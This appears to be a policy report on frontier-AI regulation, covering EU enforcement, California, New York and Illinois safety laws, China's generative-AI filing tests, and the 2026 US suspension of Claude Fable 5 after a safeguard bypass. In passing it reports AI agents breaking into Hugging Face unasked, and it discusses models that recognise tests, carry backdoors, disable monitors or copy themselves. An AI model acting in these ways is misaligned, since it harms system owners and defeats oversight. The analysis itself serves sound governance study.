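Under the acceptance test, the developer judges its own case by its own criteria. Competitors' criteria will seem the natural benchmark, and a company whose model exceeds its limit has a strong reason to conclude that the limit was badly drawn. An outsider can't easily tell whether a revised limit, such as Anthropic's new threshold for novel biological weapons, is an honest improvement. For the test to work as a separate condition, somebody other than the developer has to be able to decide that a criterion is too lax and enforce that decision. Some US states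 have turned to outside audits for part of this task.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In the EU the task falls to the Commission. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

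The Commission has begun by making its first binding requests for information. These requests are the mildest of its powers, and making one does not involve deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. The AI Office can still use them to ask how a developer arrived at its tiers for loss of control, what results would have made it stop, and whether it changed the criteria after seeing the test results. Companies that give false answers risk a fine.

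The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model could turn the Code into something like the Kalkar standard. To use it against a model that has harmed nobody, the Commission would have to argue that the developer accepted too much risk, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit. The Code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet assess fully, but they don't require developers to delay releasing models that pose such risks. The Commission would also have to defend its decision in court against a developer that had used the best methods available and could point to several competitors selling similar models. The German authorities, by contrast, had one reactor of this kind to consider, and they could withhold permission before anyone was using it.

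## How US states rewrote the duty to show safety, 2024–2026

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, but none requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Earlier bills in California and New York came closer, as both would have barred the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe. For a time, California's bill would also have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce such a model. Over two years, legislators softened these duties and then replaced them with a duty to publish a safety plan and follow it.

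### SB 1047: from excluding a danger to taking care

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California on 7 February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to others of similar ability. Its purpose was to prevent mass casualties from biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, and equally costly damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them, a category that covers misalignment.

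In this first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It could do so if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a capability for such harm or came close to having one, which is an inability argument with a safety margin. It could also do so if the model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than another model that already had a positive safety determination.

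A developer that could not make the determination could still train and release the model, so the determination was not a licence. Making it exempted the developer from most of the bill's other duties. Without it, the developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the model would have no hazardous capability or that the safeguards would prevent critical harm. A developer in Anthropic's position in May 2025, unable to rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help people make biological weapons, would have had to meet these requirements. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a March version of the bill that also excused honest mistakes about the determination if the developer reported them promptly and stopped running the model.

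The bill also required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained that an individual could use it to cause critical harm. This rule covered only misuse, although the matching rule on training also mentioned harm by the model itself.

By June the bill called the determination a "limited duty exemption", and a developer qualified by giving reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", because a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it before knowing the result. The Chamber was right that developers cannot test a model before training it, but wrong that this would stop all training, since a developer without the exemption could proceed under the bill's other rules.

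The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes this objection and proposes removing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks. The committee also turned "refrain" into a plain prohibition and extended it to harm that the model itself might cause. From 2028, a developer would also have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before release. The auditor would have had to certify, among other things, that the developer's protocol gave reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk. This is much the same judgement as a licensing authority would make, although the committee insisted that the bill did not create a licensing regime.

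The final text that the California Legislature passed in August, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), left out the certificate and required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance".

| Version | What a developer would have had to show | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | That it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability or, failing that, that its protocol gave reasonable assurance against critical harm | Audits "as appropriate" |
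| June 2024 | That its protocol gave reasonable assurance against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Auditor's certificate before release, from 2028 |
| August 2024 | That it took reasonable care to avoid producing such a model | Annual audit, from 2026 |

It is not entirely clear who asked for the last change, to a standard of reasonable care. According to CoinGeek, Wiener said he had accepted a number of amendments from Anthropic, though not all that it wanted. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* lists the new standard among the changes in that version but does not make clear who proposed it. Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, gives the official reason in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He writes that models can behave unexpectedly,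 that nobody could foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law.

An analysis by Brookings, a think tank, suggests that a misreading of the bill also contributed. Critics had claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of their model would cause a catastrophe, and a group of Caltech researchers called that degree of confidence virtually impossible. The bill at that point said that reasonable assurance did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

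The difference between requiring assurance and requiring care is greatest when no test can establish that a model is aligned. Suppose Alder's model is too capable for Alder to argue that it couldn't cause serious harm. Alder has run the best available alignment tests and found no problems, but it cannot tell whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Under the June wording, this doubt counts against Alder because its tests have to provide assurance. Under the August wording, Alder can argue that a reasonable developer could have done no more.

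The August text required courts to consider, among other things, whether a developer's protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than its competitors'. This comparison has the same circularity as state-of-the-art clauses, but it would at least have counted against Birch, which runs no tests while other developers do.

The bar on release survived to the end and was extended to cover a developer's internal use of a model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. This partly addresses METR's concern about models that companies use before release. But the bar was also narrowed to cases where there was an unreasonable risk that the model "will" cause or materially enable critical harm, where the June text had said "can". A state attorney general enforcing the bar would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable, so inconclusive evidence would have favoured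 the developer.

### New York drops the bar on release

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which included a similar ban on deployment. According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), the bill would have required large developers to write a safety protocol and prohibited them from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, puts the threshold for critical harm at 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

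MultiState also describes the bar on release as applying when the developer "determines" that the risk is unreasonable. Willkie's summary contains no such limit. If only the developer's conclusion counted, it could always release its model by concluding that the risk was acceptable.

The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill did not define an unreasonable risk or give any examples, metrics or probability thresholds. The criticism is fair. The benefits of a useful model might easily outweigh a 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion dollars in damage, which is an expected loss of $1 million, but few people would accept the same odds of a pandemic. Under the bill, someone else would have to decide which risks were unreasonable, and the Reason Foundation expected agency officials to do it.

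Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, write that she has often used such agreements instead of vetoing bills. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

These negotiations removed the ban on release, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The wiki is a secondary source, but its account fits law firms' descriptions of the amended act as a transparency law close to California's. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving a limit of $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

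When New York's amended law takes effect in January 2027, every frontier developer will have to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the report's contents, which include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items is a judgement about the model's safety. Large developers have further duties, and the law forbids false or misleading statements.

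### Published plans and the people who check them

New York was following California's second attempt, SB 53, which became law in 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish transparency reports and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents (DLA Piper, 2026).

SB 53 keeps roughly the part of SB 1047 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had liked best, but drops the earlier bill's bar on release. In an August 2024 letter, quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), he praised SB 1047 for making companies adopt a safety protocol, "whose details are up to them", and be honest about it.

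Neither SB 53 nor New York's law requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so under both, a developer need not have an outsider check its model or confirm that it follows its own plan.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a way out of an "evidence dilemma": if governments act too early they may entrench bad rules, and if they wait they leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies some power to verify the companies' claims.

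The guide contains more advice on making the law work than evidence that it works. A year after SB 53 passed, Singer and colleagues still treat it as an open question which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, has moved to OpenAI.

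Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. DLA Piper quotes the statute as requiring an "independent audit of compliance" with the section on safety frameworks. On that wording, the auditor checks the developer's conduct and not the model. Latham & Watkins likewise explains that the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied", and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the audit covers the company's internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the task differently, with auditors "examining model risks and mitigations".

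This is a form of process certification without a detailed common standard like the one for flight software. Suppose Alder promises in its framework to run 10,000 alignment tests and runs 8,000, while Birch promises 100 and runs them all. The auditor would report a failure at Alder and none at Birch, even though Alder knows far more about its model. Likewise, an auditor visiting Anthropic in June 2026 would have applied the company's new definition of the CB-2 threshold for biological weapons, not the one from February.

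The audit is still worth having because, without one, outsiders can hardly tell whether a company ran the tests it promised. The auditor will see unredacted documents, according to Wilson Sonsini, and must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, so a good one can check whether the company followed its plan and may also notice if the plan is weak. Few such auditors exist, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 date leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise.

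California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to set rules for "independent verification organizations", which will assess a model's safety, risks and safeguards, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. CIO Dive describes their role more narrowly, as assessing whether systems and models comply with state law. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the framework voluntary, so no developer has to hire one of these organisations.

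An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a new state commission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and separate "advanced safety standards" for systems that went well beyond them. The enacted law gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. It does not specify whether auditors examine a model or a company's paperwork.

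### Whether legislators gave up or chose better evidence

None of these bills demanded proof of safety. The idea that they asked for something impossible came mainly from critics' descriptions of SB 1047. That bill defined reasonable assurance as less than certainty, and the Assembly committee observed that the risk assessments it required broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. New York's standard did not require certainty either. A developer with inconclusive tests could have released its model and argued that the risk was reasonable. Still, Calvin's explanation for "reasonable care" partly supports the interpretation that the states gave up after realising they had asked for something impossible.

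On a more favourable interpretation, legislators chose evidence that officials could check. An attorney general can prove that a company made a false statement or skipped a test it had promised. Proving that a model's risk was unreasonable would be much harder without an agreed way to measure such risk. This is a good argument for disclosure, and it fits what Singer and colleagues say about the purpose of SB 53.

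The difficulty of checking safety evidence does not explain why states had to drop the bar on release, because the last version of SB 1047 and New York's bill of June 2025 each combined a bar with a written protocol. It also does not explain why they dropped audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the RAISE Act required audits as introduced, and that California's own expert group had recommended them. Nor does it explain the lower penalties, which do not make evidence easier to check. For a model whose computing power cost $1 billion, the final SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. New York's limit is now $1 million, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

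Political pressure explains these changes better. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some observers thought Wiener's August amendments weakened SB 1047 but improved its chances in the Assembly. Hochul could have vetoed the RAISE Act if the legislature had refused to amend it. The changes removed a legal ground for stopping a release more than they removed a demand for proof.

If Alder published an honest estimate that its new model had a 1% chance of causing a critical harm, and its framework permitted release at that level, it could release the model and still comply with SB 53. An auditor in Illinois could confirm that Alder had followed its framework. Under the limits on release in SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, an attorney general could have used Alder's estimate as evidence against it in court. The disclosures that states now require would have made the limits they dropped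 easier to enforce.

The main argument against combining the two is that a company might stop making such estimates if a court could use them to block its model. Outside evaluators could make the estimates instead, and SB 813 may help create organisations able to do so. But while their assessments remain voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can decline to commission one.

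## China's registration of generative AI: approval based on what can be tested

Since August 2023, developers who want to offer a chatbot to the public in China have had to assess the service's safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. More than 1,200 services have completed the procedure. China therefore already regulates AI by approval, and this has not stopped new models from appearing, because the regulator asks mainly about what a model writes, which developers know how to test.

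### Who has to file, and how

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures, 2023) covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Providers must file services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Filed services include general chatbots such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

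The boundaries are less clear for business software. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a law firm's guide for foreign companies, explains that a tool for a company's own employees is in principle exempt. Lawyers disagree about services sold to other businesses, because the Interim Measures do not define "the public".

A developer with its own model goes through roughly these steps:

1. It assesses the service against a technical standard, or hires an outside agency to do so, and writes a report.
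2. It applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which passes the application up to the national office, as *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in Guangzhou, describes.
3. If the service passes, the national office publishes its filing number.

A company whose product only calls a model already on file can follow a simpler procedure and register with the local office. Foreign companies mostly build on Chinese models. Mercedes-Benz, for example, uses a ByteDance model for its in-car assistant in China. The law firm considers it impractical for a foreign model to serve the Chinese public directly from abroad. The regime therefore gives foreign developers no advantage in the Chinese market. That condition also helped the Delaney clause and California's reactor law to last.

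China's regulator forbids services that are required to file from operating without filing, although the Chinese term for the procedure, *beian*, means putting something on record and sounds milder than licensing. When the regulator announced a four-month enforcement campaign in 2026, it put unfiled models first on its list of targets, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*. By July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products for various violations, Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports.

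The regulator announces how many services have completed filing but not how long they waited. Apple Intelligence, the AI functions on Apple's phones, completed filing on 8 July 2026 under a number that contains the digits 20250616, according to ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). If those digits are the application date, Apple waited almost 13 months. However, ITHome does not explain the digits, and an American company may not be a typical applicant.

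The latest official count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
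|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these figures do not count models or companies. The announcement also omits how many applicants failed or gave up, so the share that succeeded cannot be calculated from the totals.

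### The question banks and the pass marks

China began registering generative AI services before its technical standard was final. The government had put 64 services on file by the end of 2023, but TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, did not publish the final version of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) until February 2024. A draft had been public since October 2023. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, describes TC260-003 as setting a clear standard for the assessment that the Interim Measures require.

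Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. This national standard, usually cited as GB/T 45654-2025, is formally only recommended, but it was written to support the filing procedure, so applicants have good reason to follow it.

Both versions list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting subversion and harming the national image but also promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve are commercial wrongs and violations of other people's rights, such as copyright infringement and defamation. The last two, grossly inaccurate answers and useless answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information.

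The developer writes banks of test questions about these risks, draws random samples from them and checks the model's answers:

| What the developer checks | Smallest allowed bank | Smallest allowed sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each sample |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
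| Whether it answers what it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The main bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130 questions, and the developer can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. It has to update the banks every month. The third bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass by having its model refuse every political question.

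The standard also sets minimum pass rates for training data. People check at least 4,000 items, and 96% of those items must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that portion must be acceptable.

Suppose Alder and Birch each apply with a chatbot. In the two samples of 1,000, people find 930 of Alder's answers acceptable and software finds 945. Alder's chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%) and 12 of the 300 it should answer (4%). Alder passes, even though people found something on the list of risks in 70 answers. Birch has trained its chatbot to be more cautious. People and software each find 980 of its answers acceptable, and it refuses 299 of the 300 questions it should refuse. But it also refuses 24 of the 300 it should answer (8%), so Birch fails and has to make its chatbot more willing to answer.

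Developers can easily test whether a model meets a 90% pass mark. A model that gives acceptable answers 85% of the time has almost no chance of reaching 900 out of 1,000. The test is less reliable near the limit, because a model with a true rate of 89% would pass a single sample about one time in six. Russell wanted proof that a system never defames real people. The Chinese test also counts defamation as a failure, but a model can fail on a tenth of its answers and still pass.

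These answers are the model's raw output, so a filter that removes bad answers afterwards does not help the model pass. Ordinary users would presumably see far fewer bad answers than turn up in the test, because few users ask such questions and the developer must also screen what they type.

Developers largely assess their own services. Under the 2024 version of the standard, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality had to sign an in-house report. The company could report that its service only "partially" met the requirements if it explained the shortfall and any plan to fix it. Officials can also use the standard to assess a service themselves. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the many organisations that drafted the 2025 version, which probably helped to keep its requirements achievable for developers. CSET, which translated that version,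 still doubts that the government can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies replace their models so quickly.

### What a model can hide from this test

A reader can find almost all of the 31 risks in a text. A model that would disable its monitors or copy itself to another computer could still score 100%. The standard mentions AI that controls machinery, but the only risks it lists specifically for this use are inaccurate and unhelpful content.

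The Interim Measures also would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, even if it had happened in China, because they don't cover tests that a developer runs before releasing a service to the public.

The question banks also don't show how a model behaves on questions outside them. For content, the standard compensates by requiring developers to monitor the service, handle complaints and retrain the model when they find a problem. It also suggests that they use a bank of test questions to improve the model and then test it again. This makes a content test only somewhat less reliable, because a model that learns to avoid illegal answers across thousands of questions is learning roughly what the regulator wants. It would reduce the reliability of an alignment test much more, because the model may recognise the test.

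The 2025 standard's closest equivalent to an alignment check is a requirement that developers regularly inspect for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently, and record what they find. A misaligned model that behaves well until it has a chance to gain something would resemble a model with a backdoor that nobody planted. But the standard sets no pass mark for these inspections, and a developer can satisfy it with a method that finds nothing.

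In one sentence of its 2024 document, TC260 did tell developers to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself. It included no test for these risks. The 2025 standard succeeded that document and has higher status, but its requirements and list of risks do not repeat the sentence, so it covers loss of control less than its predecessor did.

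### Other Chinese rules that touch on loss of control

In August 2025 the industry ministry and other departments published draft rules on the ethics of AI research. The draft would require a second review by experts for certain projects, including research on highly autonomous decision systems, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The review would cover work that the Interim Measures exempt. The amended Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 is binding, but according to Mondaq its article on AI covers ethics and the monitoring and assessment of risks in general terms.

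China's commerce ministry addressed loss of control more directly in October 2026, when it proposed export limits on 23 AI technologies, including software that writes and mutates malicious code on its own. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* quotes the ministry as saying that it wants to keep AI under human control and work with other countries against the risk of losing that control. Yet the draft would almost automatically permit exports through open-source release. Nobody can take back an open-source release, so this exception does more to spread Chinese technology than to keep AI under human control.

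None of these documents requires evidence about loss of control before a company can offer a model to the Chinese public. A general AI law could add that requirement. According to Merits & Tree, the state planning commission said in July 2026 that it would speed up the drafting of such a law.

### How far the example carries

The Cyberspace Administration approved the Interim Measures in May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Evidently, a government can quickly require approval before release and still approve hundreds of services a year, if it sets a standard developers can meet. Chinese regulators could write the list of requirements that is missing from *Certified Safe* because they chose harms they cared about and could check for. They also published the pass marks, which the American review of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 lacked.

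China built the regime to control content, so it may be weak evidence of how the country would treat alignment. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) argues that political requirements increasingly shape the design of Chinese AI systems, and ABC Color also describes the rules as part of Beijing's control of online information. China never demanded proof of alignment, so it had no such demand to relax, and nobody knows whether it would hold back a valuable model that lacked this proof.

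The Chinese government cares a great deal about political content, but it accepts a model that fails up to a tenth of the test questions. This suggests it would rather have a standard it can apply than one that stops the industry. However, a company can correct a chatbot that insults a national hero, and officials can take the service offline. They might be much stricter about harm they could not reverse.

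The regulator could also add new requirements to this procedure. It now reports separately on models that run on phones and on services that imitate human companions, and it could ask for evidence about alignment through the same offices. But it would first need an accepted alignment test to put in the standard.

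## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5: approval without a published standard

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, then let it return less than three weeks later. The government did not publish any standard that the model had first failed or later met. Chinese developers, by contrast, can look up the pass marks before they apply.

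### A voluntary order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models before release. He had called off signing an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Earlier drafts would have given the government 90 days with a new model, but the final order gives it "up to" 30. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, called this "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases.

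The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cybersecurity capabilities and set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The scheme does not authorise a mandatory licence, so developers could release a model by default without having to prove anything.

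### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the agencies had built any of this. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers that pass risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic called these safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

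On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including those it employed, access to both models. The order relied on export-control rules, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls their reach over online access to a model "novel and uncertain". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Fable 5 was now unavailable until Anthropic satisfied the government, and nobody had said what that would require.

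The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The seriousness of the finding is disputed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's account with that of Sacks, who said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks was no longer the White House's AI czar when he said this, so it was not an official statement. Politico also reported that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

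Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account. The company wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed showed a few minor, previously known flaws. It added that the government had helped test the safeguards before launch.

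Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) acknowledged that the model had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said that every other model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison, but Anthropic ran it itself and had a lot of money at stake.

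The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes a fair point in the government's favour. Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so Fable 5 was only as safe as its safeguards. If people could easily get around them, the government had reason to intervene.

Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over a single narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every developer. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 50 minor weaknesses and outsiders have a 2% chance of finding each one in any given week. The chance that they find at least one in the first week is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and within four weeks it is about 98%. At these rates, a rule against any known bypass would remove almost every model from the market within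 a month. A rule that counted only serious bypasses could avoid this, but it would need a definition of "serious".

### What Anthropic offered and what the government confirmed

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, so officials were evidently relying on who the users were. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

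By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model's answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99% figure is good evidence that Anthropic closed this gap but poor evidence about other gaps, because Anthropic tested the classifier on the same technique it was built to stop.

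Anthropic also reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The old safeguards were in place when the government ordered the shutdown, so if CAISI's verdict applied to them too, it can't explain why the government changed its mind.

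The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks. It committed to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary common standard.

The government has confirmed much less in public. A US official confirmed the directive itself, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan's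 *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

None of the published extracts from the letter mentions the 99%, CAISI's tests or a required level of safety. Anthropic is the public's only source for the technical evidence. Lutnick did say on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", a remark that CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes in full. A cabinet member was therefore announcing an approval four weeks after the president had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

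### A dispute about misuse only

All of this evidence concerned misuse. The Amazon report was about what a person could get the model to do, the classifier blocks people's requests, and the promises are about jailbreaks and malicious users. Neither side has publicly addressed whether Fable 5 might attack a computer system without being told to. When Lutnick's post spoke of ensuring "alignment across the US Government", he meant agreement among agencies.

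The June order has the same focus. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes alignment with human values, to protection against threats such as cyberattacks. A separate presidential memorandum of 5 June says that AI systems adopted for national security should be "steerable, and controllable", but it applies to what the government uses, not to what developers sell.

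A low score on a test of hacking ability can still support an inability argument, which holds even if the model is misaligned. But the order uses the test to identify models that score high, and a high score doesn't show what a model will do. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests the White House finalised a few weeks later were still assessments of offensive cyber capability.

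### Ball's prediction that the answer would be "no"

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners. Dean Ball had argued against Tegmark that nobody could write the requirements for a general-purpose model, and now the government was requiring approval without having written any. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called the June order an involuntary licensing regime in practice. He wrote that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to show. The government would therefore refuse any request to release a model as capable as Mythos to the general public, he argued, until some standard gave it a sense that such models were safe. Ball has ties to OpenAI, which stood to lose from the restrictions, though he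 wrote that he was not speaking for it.

This proved wrong as a forecast within days, when Fable 5 returned on 1 July without a published standard. GPT-5.6 also reached the market after its delay, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical in cybersecurity.

Ball assumed that officials who can't tell whether a model is safe will keep refusing to approve it. A cautious regulator with no other duties might do that, but this government also wanted the American AI industry to succeed, and Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the industry. A ban also quickly becomes expensive for developers, who, according to Ball, earn back much of what they spend on training in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a 19-day shutdown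 uses up about a tenth of it.

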